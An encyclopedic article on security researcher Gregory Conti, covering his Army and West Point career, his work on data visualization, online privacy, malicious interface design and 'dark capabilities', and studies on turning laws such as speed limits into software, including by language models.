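# Gregory Conti: security researcher and co-author of studies on automated law enforcement

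## Conti's career in the Army, at West Point and in industry

Gregory Conti is an American computer scientist and retired US Army colonel. He taught for sixteen years at the United States Military Academy at West Point, became the first director of the Army Cyber Institute there, and now works at Kopidion, a security training firm. Between 2012 and 2016 he, the electrical engineer Lisa Shay, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and others wrote three linked studies of what happens when machines detect, judge and punish offences. The subject was related to his work at West Point, where the research centre he directed listed online privacy among its topics, alongside cyber warfare (West Point, 2012). Everyday objects were also beginning to carry sensors that could report to the authorities. *Life Inside a Skinner Box* (2012), a talk by Hartzog, Shay and Conti at the hacker conference DEF CON,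 gave the examples of mandatory black boxes in cars and rubbish carts in Cleveland that reveal recycling violations.

Automated law enforcement, in these studies, means a computer system that uses unattended sensors and an algorithm to decide that an offence has occurred or is about to occur, and then responds. In the familiar example of a red-light camera, a sensor registers a car crossing the stop line after the signal has changed, software reads the number plate and looks up the owner, and the system posts a fine. Hartzog (2013), in *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement*, divided the work into surveillance, analysis and enforcement (called "action" in the joint papers) and applied the term where machines do some or all of it. This definition therefore includes a camera that only collects pictures for an officer to judge.

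Discretion is the freedom of an officer, prosecutor or judge to overlook, excuse or reduce an offence. A police officer who sees a driver roll over the line at a red light to let an ambulance through might do nothing. A camera records the car past the line, and the owner is fined unless a programmer has provided for ambulances. At DEF CON, Hartzog, Conti and Shay asked what happens to discretion when no person is involved between the sensor and the penalty. They also asked whether legislators ever wrote laws with perfect enforcement in mind, where every violation is detected and punished.

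### From military intelligence to the Army Cyber Institute

Conti graduated from West Point in 1989 with a degree in computer science. His class was the last not to receive computers from the academy, so he rented one from a cadet in the year below for about $50 a year, as he recalled in an oral history interview, *The U.S. Army on the Cyber Battlefield* (2014). For his branch, the professional corps that every new officer joins, he chose military intelligence. He listed the Signal Corps, which runs the Army's communications, third because he did not really know that it offered work with computers. He was six months into his first posting, with the 24th Infantry Division in Georgia, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The division deployed at once, and he spent seven months in the combat zone.

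Signals intelligence, the interception of communications, brought Conti back to computing. In 1994, an Army programme took him to the National Security Agency at Fort Meade, Maryland. The agency both collects communications and defends networks, and Conti found that people there respected technical skill. Over two and a half to three years, he spent about 800 off-duty hours on courses he could take at his desk. He then commanded a company in England. He had started a master's degree at Johns Hopkins University in the evenings, and the Army gave him a year to finish it full time before he joined the West Point faculty.

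At West Point he worked with Dan Ragsdale, who ran the Information Technology and Operations Center, and began to attend DEF CON, which he called a game-changer. He calls himself a hacker in the older sense of someone who explores technology and uses it in ways its designer did not intend. He completed a doctorate in 2006 at Georgia Tech, where he researched how to display security data visually. He then returned to West Point in a long-term faculty post and directed Ragsdale's former centre from 2007 to 2014. By 2010 he had published two books, *Security Data Visualization* and *Googling Security*.

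West Point's Artificial Intelligence Center began in 1985 with the task of investigating how AI could benefit the Army. According to West Point, it became the Cyber Research Center on 19 March 2012, the same day Lieutenant General Rhett Hernandez of Army Cyber Command promoted Conti to colonel.

He also held two posts with US Cyber Command, the headquarters for military operations in computer networks, established in 2010. He led the support team it sent to Iraq, returning shortly before July 2010. As a senior adviser on the commander's staff, he helped develop the Joint Advanced Cyber Warfare Course.

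In June 2012 the academy learned that the Army's chief of staff wanted a cyber institute at West Point, and it assigned Conti to create it. He ran both the institute and the research centre until late September 2014, when the institute became his full-time post. Much of the work was bureaucratic. Before briefing the chief of staff in January 2015, he had to brief the academy's superintendent, a council of colonels and two committees of generals.

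He still headed the institute in August 2015. According to the Belfer Center's *Greg Conti*, a notice for a Harvard seminar, he was retiring from the Army after four years as the institute's founding director, which puts his retirement in 2016 if counted from 2012. He had served about 27 years; in 2014 he had spoken of completing thirty. He went to IronNet, a cybersecurity company, as director of security research, and by August 2019 he was its senior security strategist, according to *Gregory Conti*, a speaker page from the security conference Black Hat. He has been a principal at Kopidion since July 2020, according to The Org's *Greg Conti*, a profile on a site that compiles company staff lists and the only available source for that date. If the date is right, he probably left IronNet between August 2019 and July 2020.

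Black Hat's *Greg Conti* (2024) also lists him as a co-founder of Kopidion. He teaches courses on information operations and adversarial thinking (planning as an opponent would). In 2025, he and Tom Cross gave a talk on the harm companies' systems could do.

### The case for a separate Army cyber career

Before 2014, an Army officer could work on computer networks but could hardly make a career of it, because of the promotion system. Lonergan and Snyder (2025), in *Cultural Change in Military Organizations*, explain that central boards decide on promotions, that a board may include nobody from the candidate's own branch, and that officers reach the highest ranks by commanding battalions and brigades. The Army can also dismiss officers who stay too long at one rank. A second technical tour therefore took up years that an officer needed for the posts a board would look for. In the oral history,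 Conti said that an officer lucky enough to get a technical assignment could expect only one tour, typically had to fight very hard for a second, and that serving the second was "potentially a career-ender". He knew many who had fallen by the wayside, and joked that the Army's immune system killed off its cyber people because they were foreign to it.

*Towards A Career Path in Cyberspace Operations for Army Officers* (Arnold, Harrison and Conti, 2014) illustrates the Army's loss of skill with two curves showing officers' expertise over a thirty-year career. An officer in the combat arms, the branches that fight directly, gains expertise in nearly every post and loses a little during periods away from troops. An officer who studied computing starts with an advantage, loses it quickly in ordinary assignments, and recovers mainly during the periods when the combat officer's expertise declines.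 The authors based the curves on typical postings and did not measure actual officers' skills.

Conti had argued for some years that the military needed to manage cyber talent differently. In *Recruiting, Development, and Retention of Cyber Warriors Despite an Inhospitable Culture*, Conti and Easterly (2010) warned that unless the services did so, the new headquarters would be a "Cyber Command" in name only. Conti and Raymond (2011) were blunter in *Leadership of Cyber Warriors*, arguing that the Army promotes on the "biggest caveman in the tribe" model, which favours leaders who can carry heavy things up hills and go without sleep.

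Conti and Raymond wanted technical leaders because an officer without technical knowledge cannot plan a cyberattack or foresee its damage. A soldier who needs artillery support can radio in a map coordinate, but an officer who wants to take down a hostile website has to know that its name may be hosted in one country and its server in another, perhaps a friendly one. The same server may also carry dozens of legitimate sites, and the owner can have a copy running elsewhere within minutes. Conti and Raymond would even put a private in charge of sergeants if the private knew the system best. They argued from their own experience of leading such units and did not compare units under technical and non-technical commanders.

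Conti's proposed remedy was to develop officers continuously over thirty years. His model was General Barry McCaffrey, his commander in the Gulf War, whose questions made his staff squirm and who seemed to Conti, then a second lieutenant, to know everything. Conti reasoned that if the Army could produce such people to command divisions, it should do the same for computer networks. Arnold and colleagues worked out the details. Officers would hold a technical degree. Most would join a new cyber branch after some years in another, but a limited number of highly qualified lieutenants could join on commissioning. All would then move through increasingly difficult posts and could reach the rank of colonel while remaining technical specialists. Arnold and colleagues conceded that lieutenants who joined directly would know little about land warfare or leading troops, but argued that colleagues from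 line units would supply that experience at first and that the newcomers could serve in such units later.

This article appeared on 18 August 2014. Three days later the Secretary of the Army signed the order creating the branch, which took effect on 1 September. The article did not prompt the order, as senior officers had already been working towards a cyber branch. The U.S. Army's *Army's Cyber branch marks its fifth anniversary* reports that General Robert Cone, who headed training and doctrine, called for a cyber school and career field in early 2013. Lonergan and Snyder nevertheless give most of the credit to a loose group of mid-ranking officers, including Conti, who had been writing and lobbying since 2009 with the support of a few sympathetic generals. Their account relies largely on interviews with those officers and on the officers' own writings, and such evidence tends to favour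 the people who supply it. But it does help explain why the Army set up an entirely new branch when the other services did not, which the generals' support alone does not explain.

Filling the branch took longer. Conti, Raymond and colleagues (2015) reported in *Shaping the Army's Cyber Operations Force* that fifteen West Point cadets became the academy's first class to enter the branch directly, and that a panel selected about 140 serving officers in December 2014. They urged the Army to leave places empty rather than take unqualified people.

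The Army gave cyber the status the reformers had asked for, classing it as a combat arms branch with a number between aviation and special forces. The reformers got much less of what they wanted on promotion, which mattered most to Conti's thirty-year plan. Lonergan and Snyder found that the Army still prefers generalist leaders, promotes through central boards, and steers technically strong officers into the command track as they rise. In an interview with them in July 2022, Conti was "pessimistic that Army culture can ultimately accommodate a thriving cyber community".

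In a 2014 interview, Conti said that military doctrine for land war had been refined over centuries while doctrine for computer networks was starting from nothing, and that he hoped to write down his thoughts after leaving the service. He did so in *On Cyber: Towards an Operational Art for Cyber Operations* (2017), written with David Raymond, who had also been his co-author in 2011. The book sets out to develop operational art, the military term for planning that links single engagements to the aims of a campaign, for conflict in computer networks.

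### The co-authors and the three papers

Conti co-wrote all the studies of law enforcement during his years at West Point. Shay taught in the same department, Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. She held a doctorate in electrical engineering from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and studied sensor systems and their effects on privacy and freedom. Hartzog, who came from outside the military, was an assistant professor at the Cumberland School of Law in Alabama. He had a doctorate in mass communication as well as his law degrees, and had clerked for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning organisation. John Nelson, a colonel and Signal officer, was a professor in West Point's Department of English and Philosophy, according to Small Wars Journal's *John Nelson*. Dominic Larkin was the fifth author of the first paper.

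Conti and Nelson also wrote together on military matters. In *The Case for Cyber* (2012), they and two colleagues argued that by relying on computers for efficiency, the armed forces had lost both the manual skills and the spare people needed to work without them. The article does not discuss policing, but the group returned to the concern about what efficiency removes in its later work on law.

In 2014, an interviewer asked Conti about public distrust of government activity in computer networks after the leaks by Edward Snowden and Private Manning. Conti answered that a careless pursuit of security can threaten the democracy it is supposed to protect, and that some solutions increase both privacy and security. He also expected the Army to automate more of its work, and mentioned weapons such as the Phalanx gun on warships, with a human in the loop (who must approve a step before the system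 continues) or with a human only watching.

All three papers began at We Robot, an annual conference on robotics, law and policy:

- In 2012, Shay, Conti and colleagues, in *Confronting Automated Law Enforcement*, examined the problems of taking people out of enforcement and handing it to computers.
- In 2013, Hartzog and Conti presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, written with Shay and Nelson. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported it as the next step from the first paper: an experiment in converting law into algorithms, for which 52 programmers automated a speed limit.
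- In 2014, the same four authors brought *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, which argues for keeping some inefficiency in enforcement on purpose. The *Michigan State Law Review* later published it.

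## What computer systems show their users and what they can do

Computer users see a small part of the data their machines receive, and almost nothing of what the companies behind those machines could do. Conti has worked on this gap for about twenty years. His doctoral research at Georgia Tech dealt with network administrators who had far more data than they could read. He then studied the records that web companies keep about their users and, by 2025, the harm that companies' products could do if someone deliberately misused them.

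### Denial of information

A denial-of-information attack leaves a machine working but keeps its user from finding what matters, whereas a denial-of-service attack typically floods the machine with traffic until it stops working. Mustaque Ahamad, later one of Conti's co-authors, examined denial of information with colleagues in 2002. According to Georgia Tech's *DoI*, a research project's web page, the attacker adds noise that looks like useful information. In his DEF CON talk *Countering Denial of Information Attacks*, Conti (2005) described the target as the user's ability to perceive, think and act, and warned that such an attack can change people's decisions without their knowledge. For instance, an intruder might set off thousands of trivial alarms so that nobody reads the important one.

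Georgia Tech's network overwhelmed its defenders even without such a trick. It connected at least 30,000 computers and carried more than 4 terabytes of data a day. Its intrusion detection sensors, which watch traffic for signs of an attack, raised about 50,000 alarms a day. A handful of analysts read the alarms mostly as text and spent most of their time deciding which to look at first.

Conti worked on the problem with Ahamad, Kulsoom Abdullah, Julian Grizzard, John Stasko, John Copeland, Henry Owen and Chris Lee. They asked 39 professional analysts and graduate students in security how many alerts an hour made them feel overloaded. On average, the professionals said 230 and the students said 30. The campus sensors produced about 2,000 an hour. In 2006 the group described turning the data into pictures, since people can take in a visual pattern much faster than they can read a log. They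 built one system for noticing problems and another for investigating them.

IDS RainStorm, the first system, displayed a day's alarms for all of the university's 163,840 network addresses on one screen. The addresses ran down the screen in eight columns, with twenty addresses to each row of pixels, and the width of each column represented 24 hours. Each alarm appeared as a dot at its address and time, colored red, yellow or green by severity. An administrator could click on part of the picture to enlarge it and see which outside addresses had connected to the machines there. In April 2005, a cluster of red dots appeared around midnight across a small range of addresses, in almost the same pattern on two consecutive days. The researchers concluded that a bot, a program that lets an outsider control a computer remotely, had infected those machines.

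The second system, Rumint, displayed packets, the small units in which networks carry data. Its "binary rainfall" view drew each packet as a horizontal line with one pixel per bit, so an analyst could compare up to 1,000 packets at a glance. Ethereal, a widely used program that listed packets as text, fitted about 40 on a screen. Another Rumint view plotted which of the 256 possible byte values each packet contained, which helps tell plain text from encrypted data. Users could also replay recorded traffic with controls like a video recorder's. For a year the group used Rumint on a honeynet, a set of computers with no legitimate purpose, so all its traffic was suspect. In one typical case, a user noticed groups of nearly identical packets full of readable text, confirmed that they were spam and filtered them out.

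The evaluation was favourable but not rigorous. All the administrators who saw a prototype of RainStorm liked it, but the group did not time them against colleagues using text logs. It also tested the program on a detection system that raised about 7,000 alarms a day, well short of the campus total, and said it had yet to find out how the display would handle more. Rumint's users reported that they could analyse sets of up to 100,000 packets much better, whereas the professionals in the survey had found Ethereal difficult beyond about 6,600. These figures come from different people judging their own performance, so the fifteenfold difference does not measure how much Rumint improved analysis. The group did show that its pictures fit far more data on a screen.

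Displaying data as pictures also gives attackers a new target. Conti, Ahamad and Stasko showed in 2005 that someone who can insert even a little false data into a display can mislead the person watching it. In *Beyond Ethereal*, a Black Hat talk that same year, Conti told toolmakers to consider whether an attacker could get at a display or the data feeding it. He gave the audience the code for Rumint on a disc. His book *Security Data Visualization* (2007) explained visualization techniques to working administrators, with examples from port scans, firewall logs and intrusion alerts, and included a chapter on attacking and defending the displays.

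### How harmless records become a profile

In *Googling considered harmful* (2006), Conti turned from data that overwhelms people to data they give away. Users of free search, email and maps supply sensitive information in return for the service. Encryption and firewalls do little to protect this information, because they block outsiders, while users give it to the provider themselves. Bryant (2006) reported in *West Point*, an article for the technology site eWeek, that Conti compared each piece of data to a micropayment. A single disclosure hardly matters, but few users ever see how much they have disclosed in total.

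In *Googling Security* (2008), Conti adds up the data that users disclosed through Google's services at the time. Austin (2009) notes in a review of the book that Conti chose Google as a convenient example and thought many other companies wanted data just as much.

Whenever a browser requests a page, the server can log the time, the sender's network address and some details of the software. Large online companies combine such logs and mine them for profiles that help them target advertising, according to O'Reilly's *Footprints, Fingerprints, and Connections*, an extract from the book. A cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser, can link visits made on different days even if the user never gives a name.

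Each service gives Google information that the others lack. Searches reveal what a person wants or worries about. An email account usually supplies a name and a list of correspondents, and a request for directions may give a home address and a destination. Embedded content lets Google collect information about visits to sites it does not own. If a newspaper's page carries an advertisement served by Google, the reader's browser contacts Google to fetch it, and Google can learn which page the reader has open.

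If someone searches for a symptom, looks up the route from home to a clinic and emails a colleague about taking leave, a company that holds all three records can make a good guess that this person is ill. On its own, the search might be idle curiosity, and the route might be for a friend.

An employer can reveal information about itself in the same way, because its staff often share a block of network addresses and a domain name. In *Could Googling Take Down a President?*, Conti (2008) asked readers to imagine a search company collecting every query from their employer's addresses and every email containing its domain name. The collection would reveal strategic plans, health concerns, social networks and material for blackmail. According to a summary published by USENIX, a computing association, participants at the workshop where Conti presented the 2006 paper discussed an older example,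 in which observers had tracked military mobilisation by studying pizza deliveries in Washington.

In August 2006 AOL released the search queries of some 657,000 users, and *The New York Times* used them to identify one user whom the data listed only by number. Conti expected more such cases as records accumulated. He thought users should assume that their anonymity would last only for a certain time, just as cryptographers assume that a cipher will protect a message only until computers and methods of attack improve. In the 2008 essay, he worried less about the collection of data at any given moment than about its later use, and singled out future advances in data mining, profiling and machine learning.

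Conti assumed that Google meant no harm, but pointed out that it had to serve its shareholders and answer lawful government requests. Bryant anticipated a complaint from Google's staff that people focused on their company even though internet service providers controlled more data. Conti largely accepted the point about providers, and wrote in 2008 that they could collect, and even alter, practically everything a customer sent or received.

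Conti suggested modest remedies, such as a browser extension to show people what they were disclosing to each site, better tools for anonymous browsing, and separate online personas for different purposes. According to a review published by RSA Conference, which runs security events, the book offers eleven countermeasures but no clear solution short of giving up the services.

Conti and Edward Sobiesk, a colleague at West Point, surveyed 352 undergraduates and a comparison group of 25 middle-aged adults for *An honest man has nothing to fear* (2007), whose title sums up what the students believed. Six months after the AOL leak, only 16% of participants said they knew of it. Students who had not heard of the leak may have been trusting because they were uninformed, and the survey cannot show whether knowing about it would have changed their behavior. The comparison group is also too small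 to show much about how age affects these attitudes.

### Interfaces that work against the user

Websites can also push people into disclosing more than they want to. In *Malicious Interfaces and Personalization's Uninviting Future* (2009), Conti and Sobiesk complained that sites too often demanded personal information irrelevant to the task at hand. Their *Malicious Interface Design* (2010) studied the wider practice. They called an interface malicious if its designer deliberately sacrifices the user's experience to the designer's own goals. A close button is malicious if the designer faded it so that people watch the advertisement for longer, but only badly designed if it is hard to find through carelessness.

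Over twelve months they collected examples from websites, desktop software and physical devices such as petrol pumps. They also sent 22 undergraduates out to look for more, and asked about 75 people at a hacker conference what they had missed. They sorted the results into eleven categories:

- coercion
- confusion
- distraction
- exploiting errors
- forced work
- interruption
- manipulating navigation
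- obfuscation
- restricting functionality
- shock
- trickery

Some of the examples are still familiar, such as pre-ticked boxes for joining a mailing list, advertisements made to look like news stories, and a free version of a program that is much harder to find than the paid one. The website Deceptive Patterns includes Conti and Sobiesk's paper in its reading list as a taxonomy of dark patterns, now the usual name for such designs, though the paper does not use the term.

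Three surveys measured how users responded. In the first, 27 people at the hacker conference rated their frustration with eight techniques on a scale from 1 to 7. Every technique averaged above 5, from 5.15 for forced registration or payment to 6.96 for installing software without permission.

In the second survey, Conti and Sobiesk asked people how much frustration they expected from nine kinds of website and how much they would tolerate. They theorized that designers aim just below the point at which users leave, so they predicted that tolerance would exceed expectations. Instead, expectations exceeded tolerance for eight of the nine kinds. The 61 undergraduates rated the frustration they expected from pornography sites at 6.31 and the frustration they would tolerate at 4.39. The two figures for search engines were nearly equal, at 2.95 and 2.85, and Conti and Sobiesk suggested that Google's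 uncluttered pages had taught people to put up with less.

Conti and Sobiesk explained the overall gap by saying that people will put up with more to get content they badly want. People may instead understate what they will tolerate, since many presumably kept using these sites. The figures for security experts are less reliable still, because the expectations came from 27 people at one conference and the tolerances from 47 people at two others. Conti and Sobiesk themselves recommended watching what users do instead of relying on what they report.

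The same 47 experts also rated seven defences, including pop-up blockers, browser extensions and anonymity networks. None scored above 4.88 out of 7 for effectiveness. Pop-up blockers were by far the easiest to use, at 6.50, probably because browsers came with them switched on. If experts could protect themselves only moderately well, ordinary users presumably did worse. In *Evaluating Adversarial Interfaces*, Tate, Conti and colleagues later looked for an automated way to assess such interfaces.

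### Dark capabilities

In *Dark Capabilities*, a talk at DEF CON 33 in August 2025, Conti and Tom Cross extended the argument from data to everything a company's products can do. Cross is a security researcher who attended the first DEF CON in 1993 and also works with Kopidion. Conti and Cross use "dark capability" to mean something harmful that a company's systems could do, whether or not the company intends or notices it. They explained the idea in *The Adversarial Hacker Mindset* (2025), a Palo Alto Networks podcast interview. An earlier, more corporate conference had asked them to remove a slide about how companies might use their capabilities in a war, so they built a talk around it.

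Antivirus software is their simplest example. It searches customers' computers for files that match the digital fingerprints of known viruses. If someone gives the company the fingerprint of a leaked document, the same software will find every customer who has a copy. The pair expect most people to call this absurd, because no antivirus company would do it. They agree that a company wouldn't while it is ethical and interested in profit, but it could change its mind in a war, or a government could take it over. Their American example is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence.

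In Conti and Cross's method, staff first imagine that their company has decided to be evil and list everything its systems could then do. The list should include capabilities the company knows about but does not use, and any it discovers during the exercise. For each one, staff ask whether management, an insider acting alone, an intruder or a government might use it. Conti and Cross say that many companies already check for misuse by customers and unauthorised insiders, but usually not by their own management or by a government that commandeers the system.

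The company can then remove the capability, or redesign the system so that misuse is difficult or leaves visible traces. If it cannot prevent its own misuse, it can at least make sure that many employees would know about it. It can also invite an outside organisation to inspect it and state publicly that the misuse is not happening. If those statements stopped, people would suspect that it was. Conti and Cross compare such limits to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens, because the company binds itself while it still has good intentions.

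Conti and his co-author list many things a robot vacuum cleaner could do besides clean. It maps the home as it works, and the dust it collects contains DNA. With a microphone it could listen to conversations and report on the household's political loyalty, and with a radio it could survey nearby Wi-Fi networks or copy an office access card. It could also be made to malfunction destructively. Some of this is close to what existing products do. The pair cite other researchers' findings that some vacuums delete data poorly, some collect more than their owners would expect, and some contain code for recognising faces.

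The vacuum's floor plan illustrates the method. The vacuum needs the plan to navigate, but an intruder could steal it from the manufacturer's servers. A government at war might also want it because armies, as Conti and Cross point out, like to know the layout of buildings. If the manufacturer kept each plan only on the vacuum, it would have no central store to steal or hand over. But it could still restore that access with a software update that uploads the plans, so it would also need to open its updates to outside inspection.

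The talk contains little new evidence. An AI-generated review published alongside a summary of the talk called most of its substance "conceptual scaffolding rather than hard research" and said the vacuum examples added little to what a thoughtful listener already suspected. That criticism of the examples is fair, but Conti and Cross offer the exercise as a way for companies to find their own dangerous capabilities before an adversary does. They say people can learn to think this way, and they teach it in their courses, where students have to cheat on a test. Only a trial inside real companies would show whether the exercise finds anything that an ordinary security review would miss.

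A harder problem is that management must approve the exercise and act on the results, even though it is one of the suspects. The finished list would also be useful to an intruder or a government. Outside audits help with management's conflict of interest, as long as the auditor can inspect the system freely and the company cannot quietly end the arrangement.

The interview also briefly covered AI. According to the transcript, Cross said it is "nonsense" to expect fewer vulnerabilities in AI-generated code than in human code, because the models learned from code that people wrote. He gave no measurements, and his reasoning works only if a model only imitates its training data. Conti and Cross were more concerned about robots and drones. They said people had for decades discussed the dangers of technology companies mainly in terms of privacy, but these machines can act on the world as well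 as collect data about it.

Two months after DEF CON, at a security conference in Georgia, Conti and Cross (2025) used the same title, *Dark Capabilities*, for a different question: how companies can lawfully fight back against attackers whom governments will not or cannot stop. The options they listed include denying an adversary access to products, shaping public opinion, corrupting data and destroying hardware or software. A company looking for its own dark capabilities would want to find and restrain many of these. If it prepared them for use against attackers, anyone who later took control of the company could also use them.

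## The experiment that turned a speed limit into software

For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti had 52 programmers write software to enforce a speed limit. The results varied widely, even though speed limits seem easy to automate because both the limit and the car's speed are numbers. Given data from the same drive, some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading above the limit.

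### How the experiment worked

The drive was an hour-long commute in a late-model Toyota Prius. The researchers took the car's speed from its on-board computer and built a realistic table of speed limits by hand. According to Ars Technica, the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point. Working alone, each had two weeks to write a program that compared the speeds with the limits, decided whether violations had occurred and issued mock tickets. Of the researchers' three stages of enforcement, surveillance was already complete, and the students automated the analysis and the first step of the action.

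The researchers divided the students into three groups and told the first to implement "the letter of the law". Accounts of the other two differ. In the passage of the paper that Ars Technica quotes, the second group worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the third group also heard it explained aloud. But the sentence about the second group seems to be missing some words. Robohub contrasts coding the letter of the law with coding its intent, which would tolerate minor infractions. The researchers may therefore have told the second group to implement the intent of the law, in which case only the third group had the specification.

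Some students, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since most officers ignore the first 5 or 10 mph over the limit. Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. One said she would if she could build in a secret exemption for herself, and the rest said no.

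### How one drive can earn 40 tickets or one

An officer with a speed gun typically measures a car once and writes one ticket. A sensor that records continuously produces a long series of readings, and traffic law has no rule for dividing them into offences. The students had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or consecutive readings counted as one, whether speeding for longer was more serious, and how far over the limit a driver could go before the program responded.

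An invented example shows how much depends on these decisions. Suppose a car records its speed once a minute for an hour, and 40 of the 60 readings are above the limit. Those 40 readings form four unbroken runs of 18, 12, 7 and 3. The car goes more than 5 mph over the limit only during the longest run.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 40 |
| One for each run above the limit | 4 |
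| One for each run of at least five readings | 3 |
| One for each run that goes more than 5 mph over | 1 |

None of these programs makes an arithmetic error. The rule that counts readings is the hardest to defend, because its result depends on how often the sensor records. If the sensor recorded every second, the same driving would produce about 2,400 tickets.

Counting runs avoids this problem but creates others. A driver who hovers around the limit may drop below it for a second and then start a new run, so the programmer has to decide how long a driver must stay within the limit before the next offence counts as separate. The programmer also has to decide when to apply a tolerance, such as 5 mph. Suppose a car reaches 7 mph over the limit, slows to 4 over and returns to 7. The program issues one ticket if it groups the readings into runs before applying the tolerance, but two if it first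 discards every reading within the tolerance, because that splits the run in two.

During the drive, the car exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set at the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a commentary on the experiment from the Oxford Uehiro Centre. This is an argument for some tolerance, because a program without any would fine a driver who had taken reasonable care to obey. Red-light cameras already allow some tolerance, often by waiting 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the signal changes, according to *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015). But someone still has to choose the number, and drivers who learn that a 30 mph limit has a 5 mph tolerance may treat it as a limit of 35.

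### What the researchers recommended

Shay and her co-authors concluded that a program applies the same rule to every driver, but the rule contains the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Hartzog told Ars Technica that an officer or a judge can weigh unusual circumstances afterward, while the programmer of a fully automated system has to predict them. The researchers wanted the legislature or the police to write a detailed specification and test the software rigorously.

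They also cautioned against leaving outside contractors to code the law. Details that look technical can change who is punished, so people with the authority to make rules should settle them. They proposed a committee or organisation to set standards for automated enforcement, and wanted the code kept open to examination. Some laws might not be suitable for automation, because a computer cannot easily establish culpability. A high speed, for example, does not by itself prove that a driver was reckless.

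Harry Surden, the law professor who moderated the session at We Robot, pointed out that software was already making legal judgements unnoticed. His example was TurboTax, a program for preparing American tax returns. The tax authority had accepted its many design decisions more or less without question. When an audience member raised YouTube's automatic copyright system, which can remove lawful videos, Surden concluded that appealing against an automated decision should be as easy as triggering one.

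### How far the result reaches

The experiment shows that programmers make legal choices when they write enforcement code, even for a simple law with exact data. One well-documented case is enough to establish that. The wide range in ticket counts is weaker evidence. The researchers gave the groups different instructions, which caused some of the spread. The range also doesn't show how many programs fell near either end, and a student's program might have issued no tickets because of a bug.

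One drive and one pool of students also cannot show how often deployed systems go wrong. A real system ought to go through testing, official approval and court challenges, any of which might catch a rule that issues a ticket for every reading. But these checks sometimes fail. Colorado's computer system for managing welfare benefits included a question about whether applicants for food assistance were beggars, a term that isn't in the relevant law. Such cases show that legal errors reach the public, but not how often.

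The study later became a chapter of *Robot Law*, a 2016 collection. In a review of the book, Sousa e Silva (2016) wrote that the experiment coded New York State traffic law with satisfactory results, but possibly ignored relevant, unexpected circumstances. "Satisfactory" is too generous because, although the programs produced tickets, a driver's penalty should not depend on which programmer wrote the software.

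The Oxford commentary distinguishes a program that gets a fact wrong from one that is inadequate because some discretion would be better. Better data will correct a program that applies the limit for the wrong stretch of road. But if a program fines a driver for being 1 mph over on a hill, its facts are right, and a more precise sensor would only produce more such fines. Speeding is a strict liability offence, meaning that the prosecution does not have to prove the driver intended to break the law. The commentary suggests that for some of these offences people may really want "strict-ish liability", with some room for leniency.

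How to count offences does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. A program's ticket count can't be right or wrong until someone defines what counts as a single speeding offence. The commentary treats this as a matter for discretion, but a legislature could settle most of it in advance with a definition, which would be much harder to do for leniency towards a driver rushing someone to hospital.

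### Adding a lawyer to the team

People often propose having lawyers work alongside programmers to prevent bad translations of law into code. At the University of Michigan, Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested this with fifteen teams between April and December 2021 (*Code-ifying the Law*, 2024). Five teams were computer scientists working alone, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. Each team had up to five hours to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a web tool that would tell people how the law applied to them.

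The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel. Courts agree that each debt must be considered separately, so someone may be released from medical bills and still owe child support. The excerpt is vaguer about student loans. Bankruptcy can cancel one if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", and American courts use two different tests for that phrase. Where the meaning was settled, Escher and colleagues could check each program against a correct answer, which was not possible in the 2013 experiment. They wrote test cases about imaginary debtors with several kinds of debt and ran them through every program.

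Most of the tools, including those built with a law student's help, gave incorrect legal advice and made the law out to be stricter than it is. Several teams thought that people who had committed fraud could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One computer scientist said this "doesn't seem right" but concluded that the text seemed to mean it. Another searched for "dependents" and found the tax law definition, which differs from the one in bankruptcy law. The computer scientists spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with about 31 for the law students. The participants did not notice the errors in their tools, and the computer scientists in particular were too confident in the tools they had built.

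These results make the 2013 problem look worse, because these programs were often plainly wrong about settled law. They also show that including a lawyer is not enough if lawyers and programmers cannot explain their reasoning to each other. But only six teams included a legal expert, all of them students, and they worked for a few hours on an unfamiliar task. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those at non-profits and legal hackathons, and warn against applying the findings to large companies that have refined their software over decades. The conditions for building a speed camera under a government contract could fall anywhere between the two.

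### Language models as translators

Language models can now translate laws into code, and some tests have gone well. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) used GPT-4o to turn the data-breach notification laws of 13 US states into Python. Nearly all of the code compiled, and it scored highly for correctness. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) found that rules a model extracted from policy documents closely matched human versions, though ambiguous wording could still produce incomplete or incorrect rules. The disagreement seen in 2013 could still occur, because two programs can both follow a text closely and decide a particular case differently.

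In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) looked for such cases. They asked nine language models to turn each of ten provisions of EU law into a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no conditions leading to a legal outcome. Another program then searched each pair of trees for combinations of facts that led to different outcomes. Of the 360 pairs, 304 shared enough concepts for a useful comparison, and about half of those disagreed on at least one case. Trees that shared more of their concepts were, if anything, slightly less likely to agree.

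One disagreement was over Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which prohibits certain uses of AI. Vernie and Grabmair's test case was a system, marketed to police forces, that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' trees prohibited it and four allowed it. Four models applied the article's exception mentioning law enforcement to any police use, while the other four required the police to have acquired the data lawfully. The models had split over a real ambiguity, since legal commentators also dispute how to read this exception.

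Another disagreement came from a plain mistake by the model Kimi K2.5, which required two conditions in a case about an unfair gym contract clause when either should have been enough. Stronger models should make fewer such mistakes. They may also converge on one reading of Article 5, but that would not make the reading correct, and legislators would still not have chosen it.

Vernie and Grabmair gave the models only the text of each article, without the official guidelines or court decisions that a lawyer would consult. Each model also produced only one tree per provision, so some of the disagreement may be chance variation between attempts. But the method cannot detect an error that all the models share.

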